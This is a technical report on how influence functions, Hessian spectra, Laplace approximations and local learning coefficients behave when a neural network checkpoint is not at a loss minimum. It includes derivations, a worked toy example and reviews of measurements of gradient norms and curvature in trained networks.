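# Influence functions, Hessians, Laplace approximations and learning coefficients measured away from a loss minimum

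## What the four tools compute and why they assume a minimum

Influence functions, Hessian spectra, Laplace approximations and local learning coefficients are four tools for analysing neural networks. An influence function estimates how a network would change if one training example counted for more or less. A Hessian spectrum describes how steeply the training error curves around the network's current parameters. A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in the network's predictions, and a local learning coefficient measures how much of the nearby parameter space has almost equally low error. The standard derivation of each tool assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the training error, where no small change to the parameters lowers it. Researchers mostly apply the tools to saved networks that have not reached such a minimum. This report covers what the formulas compute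 in that case, how wrong they are, and which corrections exist.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss L(w) measures how badly, on average, the network with weights w fits its n training examples. Here the loss also includes any penalty on large weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at some point during training or at its end.

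A network with a single weight w can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose its output is w² and the correct output is 1, and let the loss be L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)². The slope of the loss, or gradient, is g = w³ − w. The curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is H = 3w² − 1. A stationary point is a point where g = 0, which here means w = −1, 0 or 1. At −1 and 1 the curvature is 2, so the loss rises on both sides and the point is a minimum. At 0 the curvature is −1 and the point is a maximum. A saddle requires a second weight. If we add ½v² to the loss, the point w = v = 0 is a saddle because it is a minimum along v and a maximum along w.

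With d weights the gradient becomes a vector of d slopes and the curvature becomes a d × d matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. Together the two describe the loss after a small displacement x from the checkpoint:

L(w + x) ≈ L(w) + g·x + ½ x·Hx

This is the second-order expansion. At a minimum, which the standard texts write w\*, the gradient is zero and the middle term disappears:

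L(w\* + x) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ x·Hx

Three of the four tools start from this shorter line. (The learning coefficient starts from a more general picture of a valley, which has the same missing term.)

In the toy network, omitting the gradient term turns a predicted fall in loss into a predicted rise. At w = 0.8 the loss is 0.0324, the gradient is −0.288 and the curvature is 0.92. Moving the weight to 0.9 lowers the true loss to 0.0090. The full expansion predicts 0.0082, but without the gradient term it predicts 0.0370. Taking a smaller step x does not help, because the gradient term shrinks in proportion to x while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to x². At w = 0.8 the gradient term is larger than the curvature term for every step shorter than about 0.63.

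People who design training algorithms keep the gradient term because they use it to choose the next parameter update. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, minimises the quadratic expansion with this term included, which gives the Newton step x = −H⁻¹g. The step is zero at a minimum because g is zero there.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning. They used them to estimate which training examples were responsible for a given prediction without retraining the model once for every example. In one case, a hospital-readmission model misclassified many of the children it was tested on. The four children in the training data had the highest influence scores, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.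 Koh and Liang also used the scores to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset and to design tiny changes to training images that flip a chosen prediction. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The derivation gives one example z an extra weight ε in the loss and follows the minimum as it moves. Write ℓ(z, w) for the loss on that example alone. The new minimum w_ε satisfies

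∇L(w_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, w_ε) = 0

Koh and Liang expand the left side around the old weights w and solve for the displacement Δ = w_ε − w:

Δ ≈ −[H + ε∇²ℓ(z, w)]⁻¹ [g + ε∇ℓ(z, w)]

At this line they set g to zero, on the ground that w minimises the loss. What remains, to first order in ε, is the influence formula:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w)

Setting ε = −1/n removes the example. The effect on another quantity, such as the loss on a test question q, is the dot product of the parameter change with that quantity's gradient: −∇ℓ(q, w)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w) per unit of ε. Multiplying by H⁻¹ takes the most compute, so Grosse and colleagues first multiply it by the question's gradient, once per question, and reuse the result for every training example.

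A more careful derivation uses the implicit function theorem. Suppose an equation F(w, ε) = 0 has a known solution at ε = 0, and the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to w is invertible there. Then the solution changes smoothly with ε, and the theorem gives its derivative with respect to ε. For influence functions, F is the gradient of the reweighted loss and the matrix is H. The checkpoint solves the equation at ε = 0 only if g = 0, so the theorem can't be applied there when the gradient is non-zero.

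### Hessian spectra

The Hessian's spectrum is the list of its eigenvalues h₁, h₂, …, and the largest is a common measure of sharpness. Researchers use the Hessian to study the shape of the loss and the dynamics of training, and to build measures of how well a network will generalise to new data (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, 2026). *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the eigenvalues measure how sharp the loss is near a stationary point because the quadratic term approximates the loss well there.

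At a minimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues indicate how wide the basin is in each direction. Along a direction with eigenvalue h, the loss rises by t at a distance of about √(2t/h), so the basin is narrow where the eigenvalue is large and nearly flat where it is close to zero. In the toy network at w = 1, where h = 2, the formula gives a distance of 0.1 for a rise of 0.01; the true distances are 0.106 on one side and 0.095 on the other.

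Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues doesn't require g = 0, since a smooth loss has second derivatives everywhere. People assume g = 0 afterwards, when they interpret the eigenvalues as the shape of a basin with the checkpoint at the bottom. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compute the top eigenvalues at checkpoints from early in the training of language models. They make this assumption in their theory of the late phase, which places the model close to a global minimum and writes the loss as a quadratic with no gradient term.

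Some uses of the Hessian's spectrum don't require a minimum. Zhou and colleagues also ask whether two nearby training runs drift apart. The gap between the runs changes at each step by the difference between their two gradients. To first order, that difference is H times the gap, whatever the gradient g is. For plain gradient descent, stability therefore requires a step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H, both at a minimum and away from one.

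### Laplace approximations

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Computing the posterior exactly requires an integral over all possible weights, which is infeasible for a deep network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the posterior's highest point.

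Let L include the prior as a penalty, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). Its peak is then a minimum of L. Substituting the shortened expansion gives

exp(−nL(w\* + x)) ≈ exp(−nL(w\*)) · exp(−½ x·(nH)x)

The last factor is a Gaussian in x with mean zero and covariance (nH)⁻¹. Broad valleys give wide uncertainty about the weights, narrow valleys give little. The total volume under the curve is the model evidence, the probability that the model gives to the training data:

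log p(data) ≈ −nL(w\*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det(nH)

*Laplace Redux* (2021) derives the same two results from the integral. Users can use the evidence to choose settings such as the strength of the prior without holding back data for validation. Its first term rewards fit, and the determinant penalises models whose weights must be finely tuned to achieve it. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for the method, calls this a trade-off between complexity and expressivity.

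The Laplace approximation uses g = 0 to drop the first-order term. *laplax* drops it "due to the assumed local optimality" of the weights, and *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (2023) makes the same assumption. If the term stayed, the exponent would contain −n g·x, and a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint would no longer match it.

A popular variant, the linearised Laplace method, first replaces the network with a linearised model, whose output is the network's output at the checkpoint plus its first-order change as the weights move. As Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, the linearised model has the same outputs and first derivatives as the network at the checkpoint, so its loss has the same gradient there. If the network is at a minimum, the linearised model is too, and the first-order term in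 the expansion of the loss vanishes for both. The method then gives a closed-form error bar around the network's own prediction. Because the two gradients are the same, linearising does not remove a nonzero gradient, and Antorán and colleagues name the minimum as a core assumption of the method.

### Local learning coefficients

Eigenvalues describe a valley poorly when its floor is flat in some directions, and neural networks have many such directions because different weights can produce the same function. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned the idea into a number for a single minimum. Take a small ball around w\* in which no point has a lower loss than w\*. Let V(t) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than t. As t shrinks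 towards zero,

V(t) ≈ c · t^LLC

with an extra logarithmic factor at some minima. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. For the loss w² the low-loss interval has width 2√t, so the LLC is ½. For w⁴ the width shrinks only as the fourth root of t and the LLC is ¼. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights: w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, and w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of ¼. When the Hessian is invertible the answer is always d/2, half the number of weights. A lower value means a more degenerate minimum, with more low-loss volume at any small tolerance. The LLC is also, roughly, the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved.

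Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent by localised sampling. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes noisy gradient steps, each computed on a small batch of data, with a pull back towards the checkpoint; the general technique is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The weights it visits approximate a distribution proportional to

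exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²)

where γ sets the strength of the pull and β = 1/log n sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ (average sampled loss − checkpoint loss)

The shortened expansion serves as a check. In a quadratic valley, each direction with eigenvalue h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), which is zero for a flat direction and close to ½ when γ is small compared with nβh. If γ is that small for all d directions, the total is close to d/2, as it should be.

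The minimum enters this tool twice. The definition needs a ball with no lower point in it: on a slope, about half of every small ball lies below the checkpoint, and the volume of that half does not shrink as t goes to zero. The estimator then uses the checkpoint's own loss as the floor from which it measures everything else. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) spells out the symptom. At a true minimum the estimate is positive, and a negative one means that the sampler found a substantial region of lower loss. The subtraction itself works at any checkpoint, but away from a minimum, Cai (2026) writes in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, its result is not an LLC estimate. (A further gap exists even at a minimum: the definition concerns the expected loss on fresh data, while the estimator uses the training loss.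 Lau and colleagues report no ill effects from this in their experiments.)

### Zero gradient, no negative curvature, invertible Hessian

If the network is at a minimum, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. Formulas that contain H⁻¹ also require that no direction has zero curvature, because a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. The four tools rely on these conditions in different ways.

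| Tool | Zero gradient | No negative curvature | Invertible Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Supplies the solution that the implicit function theorem follows | Makes that solution a minimum | Makes H⁻¹ exist |
| Hessian spectrum | Puts the checkpoint at the bottom of the basin | Makes the shape a basin | Not needed; zeros count as flat directions |
| Laplace approximation | Centres the Gaussian on the checkpoint | Lets the Gaussian have a finite total | Makes the covariance finite |
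| LLC | Makes the checkpoint's loss the local floor | Follows from the definition's minimum | Not needed; flat floors are the intended case |

A model can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has positive curvature in every direction at every setting of its weights, so if training stops early, only the gradient condition fails. The toy network at w = 0 has zero gradient and an invertible Hessian, but its curvature is negative. The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² fails only the invertibility condition. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero gradient, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it can't be inverted.

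At a saddle with no flat directions, the implicit function theorem still applies and the influence formula correctly describes how the saddle point moves, but this is little help in predicting what training would do. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that the response of training to a change in the loss diverges if the weights converge to a saddle, because an arbitrarily small change can send the final weights elsewhere. The Laplace approximation, by contrast, is not defined at a saddle. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that its Gaussian is well defined only if the curvature of the negative log posterior is positive in every direction.

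Flat directions are a milder problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace H⁻¹ with a pseudoinverse, which inverts H only along directions with curvature. For their convergence result, they also assume that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, where no curvature would limit how far it moved the parameters.

The literature on influence functions often fails to distinguish the conditions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces a singular or indefinite Hessian to early stopping and non-convex losses, and treats the loss of positive curvature as the problem to fix. Grosse and colleagues instead attribute a singular Hessian to there being many equally good optima, and list incomplete training as a separate problem, for which "the meaning of Equation 3 [the influence formula] is not obvious". But they also mention negative eigenvalues under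 incomplete training, though a fully converged network can have them at a saddle and an unconverged one can lack them. The confusion is understandable because real networks tend to violate all the conditions at once, but fixing one violation does not necessarily fix another. Everything below concerns the condition that the gradient is zero.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping

In practice, almost nobody inverts the raw Hessian of a neural network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Hessian usually has some eigenvalues so close to zero that inverting it is unstable. It can also have negative eigenvalues.

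The first is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The chain rule splits the Hessian in two. Write f for the network's outputs, J for their derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_out for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Averaging over training examples,

G = average of JᵀH_outJ

H = G + average of Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂fⱼ) ∇²fⱼ

The term left out of the Gauss–Newton matrix G contains all the curvature of the network function. Martens shows that G is the exact Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced with its linearised model. The usual losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the network's outputs, so G never has a negative eigenvalue. In the toy network, G = 2w². At w = 0.5 the Hessian is −0.25 and G is 0.5; at w = 1 both are 2.

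G and H agree at w = 1 because the output there is exactly right, so ∂ℓ/∂f is zero. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee this, because g is an average over examples, and their contributions can cancel while each example still has an error. G and H can therefore differ even at a minimum. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that they agree everywhere if the model is linear in its weights.

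The other part is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal and so raises every eigenvalue by λ. Even if G has zero eigenvalues, G + λI has none, so its inverse always exists. Damping also limits how much a nearly flat direction can affect the result, because the inverse never multiplies a vector's length by more than 1/λ. It slightly changes what the formula describes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the damped formula describes a model with a penalty of (λ/2)|x|² for moving a distance |x| away from where it was.

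Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix is now routine. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses a damped Gauss–Newton matrix to compute influence functions for language models, and *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) describes the Gauss–Newton matrix as the common way to handle an indefinite Hessian in Laplace approximations. In a Laplace approximation, the positive constant added to the diagonal comes from a Gaussian prior, so it is part of the model rather than a numerical aid.

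Neither change affects the gradient. Martens's quadratic model of the loss, which uses G in place of H, still contains the term g·x. At w = 0.8, the toy network's Gauss–Newton curvature is 1.28, which is positive and invertible even without damping, but its slope is still −0.288. A damped Gauss–Newton matrix lets the influence and Laplace formulas return a finite answer at any checkpoint, but interpreting that answer where the gradient is nonzero requires a separate derivation for each tool.

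## Measurements of how far trained networks are from a minimum

Early measurements came from small networks, most of them trained on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digit images. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained convolutional networks with 819,557 weights for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks classified every training image correctly by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving. Lipton concluded that they were crossing a large flat region and had not reached a stationary point. The evidence is indirect because Lipton measured distances between saved weights, not gradients. A network can also classify every image correctly while its loss is still falling.

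Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained networks with 18 to 434 weights to separate two clusters of points. At the end of training, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was about 0.0001, and the Hessian still had small negative eigenvalues. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images well past the point where the loss levelled off. The Hessian again had negative eigenvalues, though they were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. The fraction of eigenvalues that were negative stayed the same as the hidden layer grew from 10 to 70 units. Sagun and colleagues inferred that training had not yet found a minimum and thought it might take exponentially long to find one.

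Small negative eigenvalues can still matter for the loss. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained an MNIST network with 3.3 million weights and searched along individual eigenvectors for the lowest loss. The loss decreased most along directions of negative curvature. The possible decrease along these directions did not shrink during training, while the decrease along directions of positive curvature did. Directions of positive curvature were far more numerous, so their decreases still added up to more. The second-order expansion matched the true loss well along the direction of largest positive curvature, but it failed along the direction of most negative curvature once the step exceeded about 0.05 times the gradient's component in that direction.

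It is tempting to read a negative eigenvalue as a sign that the network is near a saddle. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, give another explanation. They picture a valley whose floor consists entirely of minima and whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. A loss with two weights shows the effect:

L(a, b) = ½a²(2 − b²)

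Every point with a = 0 and b between −√2 and √2 is a minimum. At a = 0.1 and b = 0, close to one of these minima, the loss is 0.01 and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −0.01. The negative eigenvalue appears because the loss rises less steeply with a as b moves away from zero. With b = 0, this eigenvalue is −a² and the loss is a², so both approach zero as a does.

Wei and Schwab tested this prediction on a network with 6,220 weights and 500 MNIST images. They first trained it to a minimum, then continued training with different batch sizes and step sizes so that the loss hovered at different levels above the minimum. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to the training loss, with a fitted slope of −40.07 and an intercept close to zero. This is only one small network, but it shows that negative curvature can come from being slightly above a valley of minima.

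### Gradient norms in larger networks

In larger networks, the gradient can stay far from zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Under the usual schedule, which divides the learning rate (the step size) by 10 every 30 epochs, the loss levelled off within each stage while the gradient norm stayed roughly constant. They then held the learning rate at 0.01 for 300 epochs to check whether the network needed longer training. The loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not fall. They found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model, under both constant and decaying learning rates.

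Measuring a gradient norm on too little data makes it look larger than it is. If a batch of m examples gives the gradient g plus random noise, the expected squared norm is

E|g_batch|² = |g|² + σ²/m

where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. On ImageNet the estimated norm fell from 2.68 at the smallest batch size to 0.70 at about 160,000 images. The excess in the squared norm roughly halved with each doubling of the batch, as the formula predicts, and the estimate had almost stopped changing by the end. Most of the 2.68 was noise, then, but the 0.70 was not.

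Zhang and colleagues also report that the gradient norm did fall to about zero for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images. They expected this because the network can fit all of CIFAR-10, and with the cross-entropy loss, a training loss near zero forces the gradient towards zero as long as the weights stay bounded. Whether the gradient vanishes therefore depends heavily on whether the network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Large language models generally can't fit theirs this closely, because text is partly unpredictable.

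A point with a very small gradient can still be far from any stationary point. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, ran an algorithm for finding stationary points on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained on shrunken MNIST images. Only 14 of 100 runs reached a likely stationary point, which they defined by a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰. Another 28 ended in what they call gradient-flat regions, where the Hessian multiplied by the gradient is almost zero. The loss there changes almost linearly along the gradient direction, so the curvature can't be used to predict where the slope will end.

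Their one-dimensional example is ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x, which has zero curvature at x = √2, where its slope is about 3.3. The slope is at a local minimum there, so an algorithm that tries to reduce the slope gets stuck, even though the only stationary point is at x = −3. In the autoencoder, one run stopped in such a region with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, lower than any value Frye and colleagues saw in ordinary training of the same network.

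### Why training stops short

A trained network may not be at a minimum simply because people stop training when the loss or test accuracy no longer improves meaningfully, or when a fixed budget of data runs out. Neither rule requires the gradient to be zero. Sometimes there is also no minimum to reach. If a classifier can label every example correctly, the ordinary cross-entropy loss can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow without limit. Wei and Schwab changed the training labels slightly in their experiments so that a true minimum would exist.

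Gradient noise is another reason. Each step uses a random batch, so the weights keep jittering after the loss has levelled off. Suppose that a step of size η follows a batch gradient with mean squared length G², and that the curvature along the step is h. To second order, the expected change in the loss is

−η|g|² + ½η²hG²

The first term is the decrease in loss from following the gradient, and the second is the increase from overshooting. The average loss stops changing when they cancel, which happens at |g|² = ½ηhG². So with noise and positive curvature, the gradient is nonzero even when the loss curve is level. Zhang and colleagues derive a relation of this kind and call the argument heuristic. In their constant-rate ImageNet runs, a smaller learning rate gave a larger gradient, despite the factor of η in the relation, because the curvature and the noise both rose.

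Even without noise, the weights can't settle at a minimum if the step size exceeds the stability limit from the previous section, 2 divided by the largest curvature. The toy network has curvature 2 at w = 1, so it can settle there only if η is below 1. With η = 1.2, it eventually alternates between w = 0.731 and w = 1.140. Its loss alternates between 0.054 and 0.022, so the average loss is constant, but the gradient has size 0.34 at every step.

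Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove a general version. Under mild conditions, for almost every starting point, gradient descent can't converge to a stationary point where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. They call training in this regime unstable convergence because the loss can still fall over the long run. In their experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the threshold 2/η set to 30, networks with nonlinear activation functions kept improving, while a network without them diverged. One explanation is that the loss flattens out away from the minimum, so overshooting doesn't lead to an even larger step.

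Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moves the stationary point. Adding 0.05w² to the toy loss shifts its minimum from w = 1 to about 0.949. The gradient of the penalised loss is zero there, but the gradient of the original loss is −0.095. A gradient computed without the penalty will therefore be nonzero even at a fully converged checkpoint.

In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay can remove the loss's stationary points. Normalisation makes the output independent of the overall scale of some weights, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. The gradient of the data's contribution to the loss is therefore perpendicular to the vector of those weights, while the gradient of the weight decay penalty is parallel to it. Perpendicular gradients can't cancel, so Ahn and colleagues conclude that the penalised loss has no stationary point unless those weights are all zero. Real implementations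 add a small constant to the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This can create stationary points, but they are so sharp that training with a practical step size would not settle at them.

### Sharpness in language-model training

The 2026 papers on language models mostly report sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and report less on the size of the gradient. Zhou and colleagues tracked sharpness in models with 93 million and 170 million weights. It was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. Training usually begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually, because a large learning rate early on would exceed 2 divided by the sharpness.

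Gradient noise matters more later in training. Zhou and colleagues found that small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 all had almost the same effect on the validation loss. Each change reduces the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16. In their theory, this results from gradient noise around a nearby minimum, but they did not measure the distance to that minimum. If noise keeps a model's loss above the minimum, a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays will be further above it than one saved afterwards.

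Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, followed sharpness through the decay itself. Their models used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the typical size of its past gradients. The curvature that matters for stability is then the Hessian with the same rescaling applied. This rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. With weight decay of strength γ, the threshold for Adam is

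(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ sets how much of the previous steps' direction each step keeps. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so the threshold is close to 38/η.

Learning-rate decay therefore reduces the noise, which lets the loss fall, and raises the threshold, which lets the weights move into sharper regions. A Hessian spectrum from the end of training partly reflects the learning-rate schedule, so two checkpoints of the same model can differ in sharpness because of the schedule alone.

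Sharpness fell in Zhou and colleagues' runs, which seems to contradict the progressive sharpening that others report, in which curvature rises until it reaches the threshold. Timing explains part of the difference, since Kalra and colleagues describe an early fall followed by a long rise. The two groups also measured different quantities, because Zhou and colleagues computed the Hessian's eigenvalues without Adam's rescaling.

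### How critical sharpness works

Finding the largest eigenvalue of a large model's Hessian takes a lot of compute. The usual algorithms multiply the Hessian by a vector up to hundreds of times, and some of the fast attention code used in language models doesn't support the second derivatives this requires. Kalra and colleagues use a measure called critical sharpness, which takes less compute and requires only evaluations of the loss.

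Critical sharpness is measured along the direction Δ of the optimiser's next update. Moving the weights by −ηΔ normally lowers the loss when η is small, but as η grows, the step eventually overshoots and the loss returns to its starting value. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η beyond which the loss is higher than its starting value, and critical sharpness is 2/η_c. To find η_c, the algorithm doubles or halves an initial guess until it has one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint until the two ends are within about 6% of each other, and takes their average.

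In the toy network, the search starts at w = 0.8, where the loss is 0.0324, with a first guess of η = 1.

| Step size tried | Loss after the step | Range for η_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0084 | above 1 |
| 2 | 0.1995 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.0670 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.0299 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 1.375 | 0.0463 | 1.25 to 1.375 |
| 1.3125 | 0.0376 | 1.25 to 1.3125 |

The estimate is η_c ≈ 1.28, which gives a critical sharpness of 1.56. The estimate took six evaluations, in line with the five or six that Kalra and colleagues report for real models.

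To second order, the loss changes by −ηΔ·g + ½η²Δ·HΔ. This change returns to zero at η = 2(Δ·g)/(Δ·HΔ), so critical sharpness is approximately (Δ·HΔ)/(Δ·g). For plain gradient descent Δ = g, and the ratio is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the whole gradient points along the sharpest direction. These statements hold for a quadratic loss, but in the toy network critical sharpness at w = 0.8 is 1.56 while the local curvature is 0.92, because the search crosses the valley to the other side, where the curvature is higher.

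Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. It kept rising through pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and the shorter stage that followed. This is good evidence that curvature was still changing late in training, but critical sharpness doesn't measure how far the model was from a minimum. On the loss ½hw², for example, plain gradient descent gives a critical sharpness of h at every distance from the minimum. Critical sharpness is undefined at an exact stationary point, because the gradient gives no direction to step.

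### Curvature on a different loss

A checkpoint can be at a minimum of one loss and on a slope of another. This matters for the negative curvature reported in Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, whose experiments include the language model Qwen3-8B. They adapted pre-trained models to particular tasks without computing gradients, and estimated curvature along 8,000 random directions z as

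[L(w + εz) − 2L(w) + L(w − εz)] / ε²

The curvature estimates included both positive and negative values within a single optimisation step. But L is the loss on the downstream task, which pre-training did not minimise, so negative curvature in L is not evidence that pre-training ended away from a minimum of its own loss.

The estimates also depend on the loss over a wider region than a Hessian, which describes curvature at a single point. Every entry of z is 1 or −1, so all the weights move at once. For a model with 13 billion weights, Chaubard and colleagues report good results with a learning rate of 0.0005 and recommend setting ε to the same value. This moves the weight vector a Euclidean distance of about 57. Dividing by ε² also magnifies numerical error. At this ε, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the curvature estimate by 4,000.

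### Indicators a reader can compute

The gradient norm is the most direct check, provided it includes any weight penalty and is computed on enough data. Sampling noise can be averaged out by taking the dot product of gradients g₁ and g₂ from two independent batches, which takes little compute. The expected value of this product is |g|², and repeating the calculation over many pairs gives an error bar. However, the norm doesn't measure how far the loss is above its minimum. If the loss is quadratic, the excess along a direction with curvature h is g²/(2h), where g is now the gradient component in that direction. A component of 0.1 corresponds to an excess of 0.00005 if h is 100, but 0.5 if h is 0.01. The norm also changes when the weights are rescaled, as curvature does, so values from different networks are hard to compare.

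Finding the most negative eigenvalue requires the full Hessian, because the Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative eigenvalues. A clearly negative value rules out a minimum, but a model can have no negative eigenvalues and still not be at a minimum, as in the earlier example of logistic regression stopped early. Alain and colleagues found that the three most negative eigenvalues took much more computation than the twenty largest. They also found that the directions were unstable. For example, the most negative direction at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other points in training.

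The third check is to continue training and see how far the loss falls. This measures the remaining gain directly in units of loss, but it requires first lowering the learning rate or removing the minibatch noise. At a fixed rate the loss may not fall at all, as in the 300-epoch ImageNet run. Wei and Schwab removed the noise by switching to full-batch gradient descent, which brought their CIFAR-10 networks down to a training loss of about 0.005. A small fall is still ambiguous, because progress along nearly flat directions can be too slow to notice. A large fall shows that the checkpoint's loss was well above the minimum, but the extra training also changes the weights, so the results of any tool applied afterwards describe the new checkpoint.

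## Derivations for the Hessian and the Laplace approximation

The negative eigenvalues described above are second derivatives with respect to the weights. The weights are only one way to parameterize the functions a network can compute, and away from a stationary point a different parameterization can change the sign of the curvature. The Laplace approximation has the same problem because it uses the same Hessian, and it also leaves the gradient out of an integral. Both errors can be shown with short derivations and corrected.

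### How the Hessian depends on the coordinates

Suppose we write the weights w as a smooth, invertible function of new parameters φ. Programmers often make such changes. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives the examples of storing a variance as its logarithm and storing a weight vector as a length and a direction. The network's predictions and loss stay the same.

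For a single weight, the chain rule gives the slope in the new coordinate as L′(w)·w′(φ). Differentiating again gives the curvature:

d²L/dφ² = L″(w)·w′(φ)² + L′(w)·w″(φ)

The first term is the old curvature times a positive factor. The second is the gradient times the bend in the change of coordinates. With d weights, let A be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to φ. Then

H_φ = AᵀHA + Σₖ gₖ∇²wₖ

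*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) derives this formula and points out that the last term vanishes at a stationary point, where every gₖ is zero.

Take the loss L = ½(w − 1)² with w = e^φ. The curvature in w is 1 everywhere. Both derivatives of e^φ equal w, so the curvature in φ is

w² + (w − 1)w = 2w² − w

At the minimum, w = 1, the second derivative with respect to log w is also 1. At w = 0.25 it is 0.0625 − 0.1875 = −0.125, so the loss curves downwards there as a function of log w, even though it curves upwards as a function of w.

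At a stationary point, H_φ = AᵀHA, so H_φ has the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H, though their sizes can change. Wherever the gradient is not zero, some coordinate system makes the whole Hessian vanish. One such system uses the loss itself as a coordinate, which makes the loss linear.

The toy network with output w² has both kinds of negative curvature. At w = 0.5 its Hessian is −0.25, but the negative sign depends on the choice of coordinate, because in terms of u = w² the loss is ¼(u − 1)², which has curvature +0.5 everywhere. At the maximum, w = 0, every valid coordinate gives negative curvature. The coordinate u isn't valid around that point because its derivative with respect to w is zero there. Counting the negative eigenvalues at a checkpoint doesn't distinguish these two cases.

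The Hessian in the original weights still matters for studying training, because gradient descent takes its steps in those weights. Whether two nearby runs drift apart depends on that Hessian, not on the Hessian in other coordinates. The coordinate problem does affect claims about the shape of the loss, such as that a checkpoint lies near a saddle.

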